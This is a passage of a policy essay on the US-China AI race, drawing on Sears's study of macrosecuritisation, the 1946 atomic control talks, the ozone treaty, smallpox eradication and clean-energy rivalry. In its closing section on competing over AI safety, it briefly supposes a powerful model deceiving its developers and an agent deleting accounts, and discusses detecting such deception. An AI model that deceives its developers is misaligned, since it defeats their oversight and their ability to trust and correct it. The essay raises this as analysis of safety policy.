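Whether good rules slow innovation also affects what it would take for governments to keep them. If they don't, a government loses nothing by keeping its rules, even if its rival drops them, so it needs only to be persuaded of that fact. If they do, each government may want its rival to keep its rules too, which requires some kind of agreement. The answer probably differs from rule to rule. Requiring companies to report accidents should delay them very little, while making them wait for proof that a model is safe could delay them by years.

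The evidence that China is deregulating is also weaker than the phrase "mutually assured" suggests. Abiri points to China's July 2023 rules on generative AI. The government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, and Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous". But the government kept security assessments and the registration of algorithms, and has added further rules since. The Five-Year Plan calls for managing AI's risks over its whole life cycle, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

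Sheehan uses China as a counter-example to the idea that a country that regulates AI will lose the race. China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI since 2021, and Sheehan considers them the most extensive and burdensome in the world. The 2023 rules slowed companies at first. Some waited months for permission to release a model, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China's best models were far behind American ones when the rules took effect, yet within two years DeepSeek had alarmed Silicon Valley.

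Sheehan credits this success more to China's researchers and large technology companies than to regulation, and doesn't claim that regulation caused it. The government also made regulation less burdensome by issuing narrow rules quickly, leaving many details to technical standards that companies helped write, and learning from frequent meetings with developers.

The example shows that a country with demanding AI rules need not fall behind. However, nobody knows how quickly China would have caught up without the rules, and a follower that can learn from the leader's models may cope with delays more easily than the leader would. Most of the Chinese rules concern the output that models give the public. They did not stop companies from training more capable models, so the example is much better evidence about testing and labelling than about a pause.

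### Whether leaders would compete anyway

Many people would reply that the competition does not depend on how anyone talks about it. AI can make armies stronger and companies richer, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can be sure of the other's intentions. In July 2017, before most of the American speeches that critics now blame, China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a few companies and one between the superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh would accept that the companies are racing, and they would still want to beat each other if nobody mentioned China.

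Talk can still intensify a competition that it did not start. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson devised a model of arms races in which each country reacts to the other's weapons. In a simplified version, each country spends 50 units on AI for its own reasons, plus half of what it thinks its rival spends:

American spending = 50 + 0.5 × perceived Chinese spending

Chinese spending = 50 + 0.5 × perceived American spending

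If the United States and China each spend 50 units plus half of what they believe the other spends, both spend 100 when their information is accurate. If Americans always overestimate Chinese spending by 20 units, American spending settles at about 113 and Chinese spending at about 107. The exaggeration makes China spend more, as the critics claim, but most of the spending would have happened without it. If each country instead added 80 per cent of its rival's perceived spending to its 50 units, both would spend 250 with accurate information, and the same exaggeration would raise American spending by about 44 units and Chinese spending by about 36. The dispute is therefore partly about how strongly each government reacts to the other, which nobody has measured for AI.

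Researchers could learn something from the order of events. If American talk drives Chinese policy, Chinese officials should shift money and chips towards AGI after prominent American speeches, even when the United States has neither released a better model nor tightened its controls. If they mostly respond to new models and controls, the speeches matter less. Internal documents would be better evidence, because they might show whether officials cited American statements in their decisions, but China is unlikely to release them soon.

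On the American side, researchers could compare similar AI bills in states where opponents brought up China and states where they did not. Lobbyists may use the argument mainly against bills that are already likely to pass, which could make it look less effective than it is, so researchers would need to know how legislators leaned before the lobbying began.

The friendlier language that followed the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 provides another test. If hostile talk had been driving the competition, friendlier talk should eventually make both governments more willing to relax controls or accept limits on AI. The United States instead tightened its chip restrictions in November, while the two leaders were still praising their cooperation. But officials may have prepared that rule long before the summit, and two months is too short to undo beliefs that took nearly a decade to form.

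## What past dangers to all humanity show

Two months of friendlier talk between Washington and Beijing offer little evidence, but governments have been arguing since 1945 about dangers that could harm every country at once. They removed some of those dangers and came to accept others. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten of these arguments in a doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, to find out why.

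### Sears's theory and his ten cases

Sears studied attempts at macrosecuritisation, which here means persuading states to accept a danger as a threat to humanity's survival and to take extraordinary measures against it. An attempt fails when someone with the standing to speak on the issue warns of the threat and proposes a way to escape it, but states do too little to remove the danger.

The great powers are the most important audience, and they usually hear both that humanity may not survive unless countries restrain themselves and that their own nation may not survive unless it keeps up with its rivals. Sears argued that the great powers fail to act when the argument about national survival prevails.

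He counted four cases as at least partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (the forecast that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests). He counted six as failures: international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI.

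Sears reached his verdict on AI before ChatGPT came out. According to *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023), he defended the thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and died early the next year. The statement on extinction and the Trump-Xi alert channel came later. The channel might not have changed his mind, since neither government has accepted a limit on what it builds.

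Other scholars would classify the cases differently. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions whether the ban on biological weapons counts as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests adding the limits on missile defences as a case of great powers cooperating. That case fits the theory poorly, because the superpowers agreed to those limits largely for their own national security. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter than Sears and hold that no attempt concerning nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far.

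### The plan to control the atom

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. A panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, drew up the most detailed plan for doing so. The panel took its central idea from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

Oppenheimer and the others thought that inspectors alone could not stop countries from secretly making bombs, because the same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any national uranium mine would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a large head start if the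 scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages once the Authority existed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between the quick and the dead, a very plain statement of shared risk. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that Lilienthal's panel had deliberately left enforcement out of the plan to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. But Baruch had added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council.

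He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets early, while the United States would give up little until later and could withdraw before then.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. He proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Baruch's and Gromyko's schedules each left the other side exposed to cheating.

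The two sides argued most about the veto, although it probably mattered little. The only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement would have been war, and a UN vote would not have decided whether to fight one.

According to the Department of Energy, neither side showed any sign of changing its position in the next six months, but Stalin's papers show a formal change on the Soviet side. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Foreign Minister Molotov proposed adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed within two days. However, the Soviet veto would still have protected Stalin from the inspectors' findings.

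It is also doubtful that Stalin wanted an agreement. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the Americans, too, were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote useless. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The two superpowers' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

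Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Sears is right that the story of national survival won in 1946, but a better story would not have saved the plan if Stalin would have built the bomb whatever anyone said.

Governments did create a more limited body in 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants but owns no mines and cannot disarm anyone. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about lessons for AI, infers that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology.

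### Why the bomb stayed

Rendall, who also wrote about the dangers of an AI race, takes up Sears's question in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) and asks why countries adopted nuclear weapons and then kept them.

In 1945 leading scientists and many politicians thought the bomb endangered everyone, and some called for world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and industries had grown up around nuclear weapons, and the weapons had become hard to remove. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know enough about it to want to control it.

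The bomb also seemed to make its owners safer. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse. Suppose that without them a major war has a 4 per cent chance of starting each year and kills 50 million people, and that with them the chance is 0.2 per cent but the war kills 2 billion. Over a president's four-year term, the chance of war falls from about 15 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Yet the expected number of deaths doubles, from 2 million a year to 4 million. The president gets most of the benefit but leaves most of the risk to later generations, whose leaders will face the same choice and may well make it the same way.

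Voters do little to correct this. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a problem for the distant future or one they could do nothing about. Uchaev and Kvartalnov similarly find that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats.

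Rendall thinks AI could follow the same path if alignment proves long and messy, because the risk from each new model may look small while the total keeps growing. He borrows Yudkowsky and Soares's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. A company that cares mostly about next year will usually climb another rung.

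### The ozone agreement

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s.

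In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Scientists did not prove that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica until two weeks later, when they released measurements taken from aircraft. Governments then strengthened the agreement to phase out CFCs completely, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

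The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol designed it so that countries were better off joining than staying out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment. The Soviet Union obtained a clause that let it finish factories already in its five-year plan. In the 1946 talks on controlling atomic energy, Baruch and Gromyko never found such a small concession that would bring agreement, because neither thought it was safe to grant the other's main demand.

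The United States also had an unusually easy choice. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States alone had cut its CFCs, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. Cutting was the better choice whatever other countries did, so the United States faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

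Cheating on the CFC ban was possible, but scientists could detect it by measuring the air, without needing permission to enter factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

### The end of smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate it, and the Soviet Union later supplied well over a billion doses of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. His teams searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, so they could stop outbreaks without vaccinating everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

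Henderson's teams eliminated smallpox everywhere outside laboratories. They couldn't break the virus's will, because it had none, but they reduced its means to zero outside those laboratories, which Bartholomees thought could never happen to an enemy in war.

The campaign to eradicate smallpox had several advantages. The virus lived only in people, almost every case caused a visible rash, and one vaccination protected someone for years. The campaign cost about $300 million over more than a decade. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to keep the disease out, so eradication soon paid for itself.

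The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The Soviet Union donated vaccine while its military secretly prepared the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, who helped run the weapons programme before he defected, said it kept a stock of about 20 tonnes. The disease is gone, but people could bring it back. The United States and Russia still hold samples in two laboratories, and health ministers have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy them.

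### Whether the story or the incentives decided

In Sears's account, efforts against shared dangers failed where the story of national survival prevailed and succeeded where it did not. However, the sacrifice required of countries distinguishes the successes from the failures about as well. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the great powers keep theirs. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty banning them, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. Countries had substitutes for CFCs. In the failures, countries would have had to give up their strongest weapons or change how they produced energy and food.

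The incentives may therefore explain the stories as well as the outcomes, because a leader can easily speak for humanity when doing so requires little sacrifice from the nation.

| Case | Military value | Cost of giving it up | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | Very high | High | Hard inside a closed country | No agreement |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for nuclear powers | Low | Very hard | Treaty, then secret Soviet cheating |
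| CFCs, 1987 | Negligible | Low once substitutes existed | Fairly easy from air samples | Near-complete phase-out |
| Smallpox | Low for most states | None, since ending it saved money | Easy, because cases were visible | Eradicated |
| Superintelligence | Potentially very high | High | Chips are visible, but their use is not | Undecided |

The biological weapons treaty suggests that a weapon's low military value can be enough to get states to sign a ban, but that whether they comply depends more on verification. The smallpox campaign succeeded without much talk of human extinction. In 1946 Baruch spoke of human survival but still insisted on terms that protected the American lead.

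But a story can change incentives. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when it expected little new regulation. It resumed the search in 1986, when alarm about ozone had made controls likely, and said it could have alternatives ready in about five years. The campaign for the treaty thus helped produce the cheap substitutes that made it easy to keep.

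Ten cases cannot show how much each cause contributed, especially when whoever judges which framing prevailed already knows the outcome. Framing a problem as a shared danger probably helps most when acting on it requires a moderate or shrinking sacrifice. When leaders expect a weapon to decide their country's survival, the record gives little reason to think words alone will stop them.

### The argument over "Situational Awareness"

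In 2024 a critic applied Sears's theory to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", which called for America to lead in building superintelligence. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of the essay's 7 uses of "existential", 3 referred to an "existential race" with China and only 1 clearly referred to the danger of AGI to humanity. The scenario that most kept Aschenbrenner awake, he wrote, was China or another adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion.

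These counts show which frame Aschenbrenner preferred, but only crudely. "National security" is also the usual name for a group of officials and agencies, and someone can want them to act because humanity is in danger.

The critic's more important argument is that Aschenbrenner's plan undermines itself. Aschenbrenner wanted to build a lead and then give up some of it to work on safety. To get the money and secrecy for such a project, he would have to persuade the government that national survival depended on winning. Officials who believed that would be unlikely to slow down once they were ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb. The critic also thinks an agreement on superintelligence could be easier to reach than one on the bomb, because nobody has built it yet, so nobody has to give up a monopoly.

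Readers raised several good objections:

- Showing that Aschenbrenner neglected the alternative does not show that the alternative is better. One reader accepted the criticism and still thought he was more likely to be right about what to do.
- The critic had said that macrosecuritisation failure was dangerous by definition, since the term includes failing to deal with the threat. A reader replied that definitions cannot prove facts about the world. The critic conceded that the wording was poor and the definition slippery.
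- Another reader saw too much political opposition to a pause, and thought national-security officials might be the only people with enough influence over Republicans to get anything done. The critic answered that their record on such dangers was too poor to justify relying on them.
- Aschenbrenner thought researchers could probably solve alignment with a lead of a year or two, which might let them spend an extra six months on it. If he is right, the choice between the two stories matters less than the critic thinks.

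The disagreement over feasibility is the hardest to settle. The critic relies on cases in which the shared-risk frame prevailed, but most of those required little sacrifice. Hobson and Corry also question the frame itself. The language of security developed around states and their enemies, so people who apply it to humanity may keep the habit of looking for an enemy.

### What AI has in common with each case

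AI most resembles the bomb in its possible military value, and in some ways it would be harder to control. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from building more, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Private companies build AI, and much of the economy uses it. Its accidents are also harder to picture than the destruction of Hiroshima, which negotiators in 1946 had seen in photographs.

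Other differences favour an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers have more in common, and know more about each other, than those of 1946 did. Oppenheimer's idea of controlling the ingredients instead of judging intentions could work, up to a point, for advanced chips, which are hard to hide in large numbers. But banning ordinary companies from owning chips would be harder than banning private uranium mines, as the panel hoped to do.

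Some parts of AI safety are more like the effort to eradicate smallpox. A shared test for deception in AI models would make Americans safer if Chinese laboratories used it, just as Soviet vaccine made them safer by ending an outbreak in India. A rule that stopped both countries from building more capable models would face the same problem as the 1946 talks on controlling atomic weapons, because each country would worry that the other might keep going.

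The comparison with ozone depends on whether superintelligence has substitutes. Specialised systems that design drugs or forecast the weather could provide some of the benefits people expect from it, but no known substitute offers all of them, or the military power. DuPont looked for alternatives to its refrigerant once it expected governments to restrict it. AI companies might put more effort into narrower and more controllable systems if they expected restrictions on superintelligence, though they would be giving up something much more valuable than DuPont did.

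## How clean energy became a contest with China

Sears classed global warming as a failure because warnings about a shared danger had not persuaded the great powers to give up fossil fuels. By 2010 some American politicians were trying a different argument for clean energy, that China would otherwise take over the industries that replaced coal and oil.

### From Sputnik to the Inflation Reduction Act

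On 29 November 2010 Steven Chu, President Obama's energy secretary, called China's success in clean energy a new "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that pushed the United States into the space race in 1957. China already made 40 per cent of the world's solar panels and was installing wind power faster than any other country, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Chu*. Chu wanted the United States to respond with research, for example on batteries that could power a car for 500 miles.

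Congress had just failed to pass a broad energy bill, and Greentech Media's *A Sputnik Moment for Renewable Energy* said the next Congress was unlikely to pass one. Presenting clean energy as a contest with China might appeal to politicians who doubted climate science. Chu still appealed to the shared danger as well. In the same speech, EESI (2010) reported, he compared climate sceptics to homeowners who are told repeatedly that their wiring needs replacing but keep looking for an electrician who disagrees.

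Erickson and Collins (2021) went much further in *Competition with China Can Save the Planet*, arguing that seeking China's cooperation would harm the climate. China burned more than four billion tonnes of coal a year, half the world's total. They expected China to demand concessions on trade or security in return for climate promises it would not keep. They proposed that industrial democracies tax goods according to the carbon emitted in making them. At $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the tax on a tonne of steel would be $100 if making it emitted two tonnes, and $50 if making it emitted one. Chinese steelmakers would then have a reason to cut emissions, whatever their government thought about the climate.

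When three critics defended cooperation, Erickson and Collins replied that competition could also "anchor the bipartisan domestic support" the United States needed to remain a reliable climate leader (reproduced in Erickson's *Honored to Join at Foreign Affairs*, 2021).

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 was the largest climate law in American history, and much of it was about manufacturing. Buyers could claim up to $7,500 for an electric car, but only for one assembled in North America, and later rules excluded cars with Chinese battery parts. The European Union and South Korea complained that this discriminated against their companies too. No Republican in Congress voted for the Act, and Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) listed its partisan passage among the questions about its future.

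Republicans took up the contest with China for other purposes. In November 2023 Senator Bill Cassidy proposed a fee on carbon-intensive imports that was effectively aimed at Chinese goods. Sagatelova and Becker write in *How To Talk About Clean Energy and China in 2024* that by 2024 Republican lawmakers were calling clean energy itself pro-China because Chinese companies dominated the market. Chu had used the same fact to argue for building more clean energy.

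### The reversal from 2025

After returning to office in 2025, President Trump again withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement and rescinded carbon dioxide standards for cars, as Guenther recounts in *Trump's Climate Denial Is A Gift To China*. He also stopped new wind projects on federal land, and the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger people, according to the Columbia Political Review's *Why the World's Biggest Polluter Is Becoming a Clean Energy Superpower*.

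In July 2025 Congress ended the subsidy for buying electric cars and cut short the credits for wind and solar power. Twenty-one House Republicans had asked their leaders to protect the energy credits, which were paying for factories in many Republican districts, but nearly all of them voted for the bill that made these cuts. But Congress kept most of the manufacturing credits and tightened the rules against Chinese suppliers. The rivalry argument was thus more effective at protecting the factories than the demand for their products.

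The prediction of lasting bipartisan support for climate leadership was wrong. The United States never tried the carbon tax that Erickson and Collins thought would have the most effect, so their main proposal remains largely untested there. The European Union began charging for the carbon emitted in making some imports in 2026. China had extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the year before, as Erickson and Collins's theory would predict, although it also had domestic reasons.

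A contest with China also leaves open what the United States should try to win. *The Tragedy of Green Politics* points out that China makes most of the world's renewable equipment, while the United States leads in oil and gas. The spread of solar panels therefore threatens American influence and gives Americans who want to beat China a reason to sell the world more gas.

### What the race for cheap panels achieved

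The best argument for rivalry is that clean energy became cheap. China's share of solar manufacturing rose from the 40 per cent Chu mentioned to more than 80 per cent at every main stage of production, according to the International Energy Agency in 2022. Between 2010 and 2024, the prices of solar panels and lithium-ion battery packs both fell by about 90 per cent, and the world's solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts to about 2,000.

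Making more panels helped to lower their price. Historically, the price has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. Growth from 40 to 2,000 gigawatts is between five and six doublings, which would account for a fall of just over 70 per cent. Subsidies and excess factory capacity probably explain much of the rest. Installations in China therefore also made panels cheaper for buyers in other countries, such as Kenya.

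In the first nine months of 2026, Chinese exports of electric cars rose by 61 per cent, batteries by 39 per cent and solar equipment by 22 per cent, according to Kommersant's *AP* (2026). Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's clean-tech exports in 2026 to avoid as much CO2 as Brazil*, estimates that the year's exports will prevent roughly 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually, about as much as Brazil emits. That is a little over 1 per cent of the world's emissions. The headline of Delgado's *'This is a pivot point for the outlook of global energy'* (2026) gives a figure of 24 per cent, but this compares savings over the equipment's lifetime with one year of global emissions. Any such estimate also depends on what people would have used instead.

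Rivalry between the United States and China explains only part of this success. Gregory Nemet's 2019 history of solar power credits Americans with inventing the modern solar cell, Germans with creating a mass market through subsidies, and Chinese manufacturers with making panels cheap. The Chinese companies bought foreign machinery, sold to foreign customers and competed fiercely with each other. Mongabay's *China's record-breaking exports of clean tech are making a big dent* (2026) also links demand in 2026 to the energy crisis caused by the Iran war.

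The climate could benefit from China's clean-energy policy whatever China's motives were. The Columbia Political Review describes that policy as a strategy for influence more than a moral commitment. Leading the world in solar power also did not make China give up coal, and it was still building coal plants.

### Tariffs, lost research and fading hostility

A country that treats cheap solar panels as a rival's weapon has a reason to keep them out. President Trump imposed a 30 per cent tariff on imported solar panels in 2018. In May 2024 President Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25 to 100 per cent and the tariff on Chinese solar cells from 25 to 50 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) accepted that Western countries had good reasons to support their own industries but warned that a growing trade war could slow the shift to clean energy.

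John Helveston, Gang He and Michael Davidson estimated in 2022 that the United States had saved about $24 billion between 2008 and 2020 by buying solar panels from global suppliers instead of relying on American manufacturers. They expected panels to cost 20 to 25 per cent more in 2030 if governments insisted on domestic production. A country might reasonably pay the extra to avoid depending on a rival, but it would get less solar power for its money.

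The tariffs have not kept out all Chinese goods. Nurmamat (2026), in *Why China's green exports to the US are suddenly surging*, reported that these exports had risen sharply, partly because of the AI boom. Americans trying to beat China at AI were therefore buying more Chinese energy equipment.

Research ties suffered as well. In 2009, a year before the Sputnik speech, Chu helped set up a joint US-China Clean Energy Research Center. Its second phase ended in 2020, and the two governments let it lapse. Suspicion can reduce support for such work even when the science is good. In one survey experiment, people were much less willing to unconditionally support a project with scientists in China than an otherwise identical one with scientists in Germany, although many would accept the project with scientists in China if it had safeguards.

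Hostility is also an unreliable basis for a policy that has to last for decades. The think tank Third Way, which advises Democrats, found in 2023 that more than a third of American voters called China an enemy. In its May 2026 poll of 1,000 voters, a smaller share did, and 69 per cent wanted to work with China where the two countries' interests aligned. According to *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026), that was more than double the share who had said something similar three years earlier. An argument for clean energy that depends on fear of China should weaken as that fear fades, though Sagatelova and Guha did not measure whether people who stopped seeing China as an enemy also lost interest in clean energy.

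### Whether mentioning China wins support for clean energy

Polls suggested that competition with China was a promising argument for clean energy. In Asia Society's *Understanding American Voter Attitudes Toward U.S.-China Climate Cooperation*, competing with China over clean technology raised support across the political spectrum, although most voters also wanted the two countries to cooperate on climate. Third Way's *Top Takeaways on US China Polling* reports that enthusiasm for competing rose 6 points after people learned how much China was investing. But these respondents had just read the pollster's case for competing, and people can support competing with China without supporting emissions cuts.

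Lake Research Partners' *Phasing Out of Fossil Fuels Messaging RCT* (2024) compared the China argument with others. The firm recruited 3,001 American adults who were already worried about climate change and randomly gave each of them one of five messages or none.

| Message | Favoured phasing out fossil fuels |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| China's dominance of clean energy | 72% |
| Why carbon removal is not enough | 75% |
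| The physical dangers of climate change | 76% |
| Harm to people everywhere, rich and poor | 77% |
| Savings from clean energy | 77% |

The China message was the only one without a statistically significant effect. Among Republicans it raised support by 4 points, while the message about savings raised it by 17. With about 500 people in each group, however, the 5-point gap between the China message and the best ones could be due to chance. The China message was also an odd mixture, praising international cooperation and China's climate record before urging Americans to stop China from dominating the clean energy economy. A campaign group, End Climate Silence, commissioned the test. A message meant for people who don't worry about the climate might work differently.

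Park's 2024 draft, *Green Protectionism in the Eyes of the Beholder*, reports an experiment closer to the political bargain behind the Inflation Reduction Act. Some Americans read about a subsidy only for electric cars made in the United States, justified by either jobs or national security. Neither reason raised overall support. Democrats and people who cared most about the environment supported the subsidy less when it favoured American manufacturers, even though participants accepted that it would bring the promised benefits. Politicians who turn a climate policy into a contest with other countries may therefore lose some of its strongest supporters.

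Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, similarly found that a message about dependence on foreign energy made Republicans more supportive of climate action and Democrats less so. Such a message could help in a Republican district but do harm in a national campaign.

In *Climate race or collaboration?* (2024), Liu and Kuang report an experiment they ran in China in August 2022 with 331 people, most of them young, urban and university-educated. Some participants read a news story that presented climate talks as a struggle between China and the United States and used the phrase "climate change war". The others read about the two countries' policies and joint work. The story about rivalry made readers more anxious and more nationalistic, and the researchers estimate that it indirectly raised their intention to take part in climate activities by about 0.16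 points on a six-point scale.

That effect is small, and part of the evidence for it is a correlation between participants' nationalism and their stated willingness to act. The researchers also had not registered their hypotheses in advance. Still, the study suggests that talk of a race could motivate people in both countries, which may help everyone if the contest is over solar panels.

Appeals to national interest can also motivate people without naming a rival. Researchers at New York University found that describing climate action as patriotic increased belief in climate change among both liberals and conservatives (Washington Square News, 2024). In Finland, an appeal to energy independence made people more accepting of climate policy (Ahonen, Leino and Tiihonen, 2025, *Framing climate policy around energy independence enhances acceptance and perceived effectiveness*). People in France,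 Germany and Britain were more willing to support a carbon tax if other countries adopted one too (*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*).

### Two kinds of race

These studies concern energy, so what follows for AI is an argument by analogy.

The desire to beat a rival can make a shared danger smaller or larger, depending on what the rivals are producing. A solar panel that replaces coal power reduces the danger to everyone, whoever made it, so the United States can lose the race to manufacture panels and still get a cooler planet and cheaper electricity. A more capable AI system may increase the danger to everyone, including the country that loses the race to build it.

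Clean energy can do some harm, because cheap electricity can encourage people to use more of it. AI progress does not always increase danger. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, helped Firefox's developers fix security bugs. In both fields, a new product's effect on the shared danger depends on whether it replaces something dangerous or adds to it.

A race to make AI safer differs from the solar race because safety methods can also lead developers to take more risks. Suppose developers can control systems up to level 50, the limit of what Carlsmith calls their safety range, and have built systems up to level 45. A new safety method raises that limit to 60. If they then build to level 52, their safety margin grows from 5 levels to 8, but if they build to level 58, it shrinks to 2. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of response in their race model. A contest over safety therefore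 reduces the danger most reliably when a rule also limits capability, just as cheap solar power cuts emissions most reliably when governments also close coal plants.

### Competing to make AI safer

AI companies have already competed on safety. Anthropic hopes that good practices at one company will push others to match them, which it calls a "race to the top". It published a policy on managing dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within nine months. Publishing a policy takes little effort, though, and the three companies kept racing to build stronger models.

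Most people who bought solar panels wanted cheap electricity, and the climate benefit was a by-product. Reliability is a partial equivalent in AI safety. A company that lets an AI agent manage its accounts doesn't want the agent to delete them, so developers can make money from models that follow instructions. But customers can't tell whether a model would deceive its developers once it became powerful enough to succeed, so developers earn little from work on that problem, which matters most for loss of control. A more reliable model is also more useful to an army, so governments may compete over reliability without becoming any safer from each other.

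Testing could become an industry if governments required a certificate before a model could enter their markets. The country with the most trusted laboratories would then attract business and influence the standards others use. But developers might look for the most lenient tester. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Governments could reduce this risk by choosing the testers themselves and making developers pay into a common fund.

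Secure hardware most resembles solar panels, because it is a physical product that factories could make more cheaply in large numbers. But chips designed to help inspectors are much less useful if only one side uses them, and buyers may fear that the seller can spy on them or switch the chips off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied installing. American officials have had similar worries about Chinese solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid. Open designs that experts from both countries could inspect might make secure chips easier to sell.

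Any of these contests would resemble solar power only if the winner profited when its rival used the product. China gained money and influence by selling panels to almost everyone. A government that found a good way to detect deception in AI models might instead keep it secret as a national advantage, leaving its rival's systems as dangerous as before. The rival might also refuse the method if offered it, much as the United States put tariffs on cheap Chinese panels.

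Governments could make sharing more attractive by creating demand. They could promise to buy only AI systems that passed certain tests, pay prizes for methods that worked on other developers' models, or make companies liable for harm that an available safeguard would have prevented. The ozone agreement similarly helped create a market for substitutes. A safety rule for AI could also appeal to voters, since polls suggest that many Americans would accept stricter regulation even if it somewhat narrowed the US lead over China.

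Such a policy can hurt industry in the country that starts it, as happened in Germany. German subsidies guaranteed buyers for solar power when panels were still expensive, and German manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. Chinese companies then undercut them, and many of the German companies went bankrupt. This helped the climate, but a government that opens a market for AI safety would have to accept that its rival might win that market.
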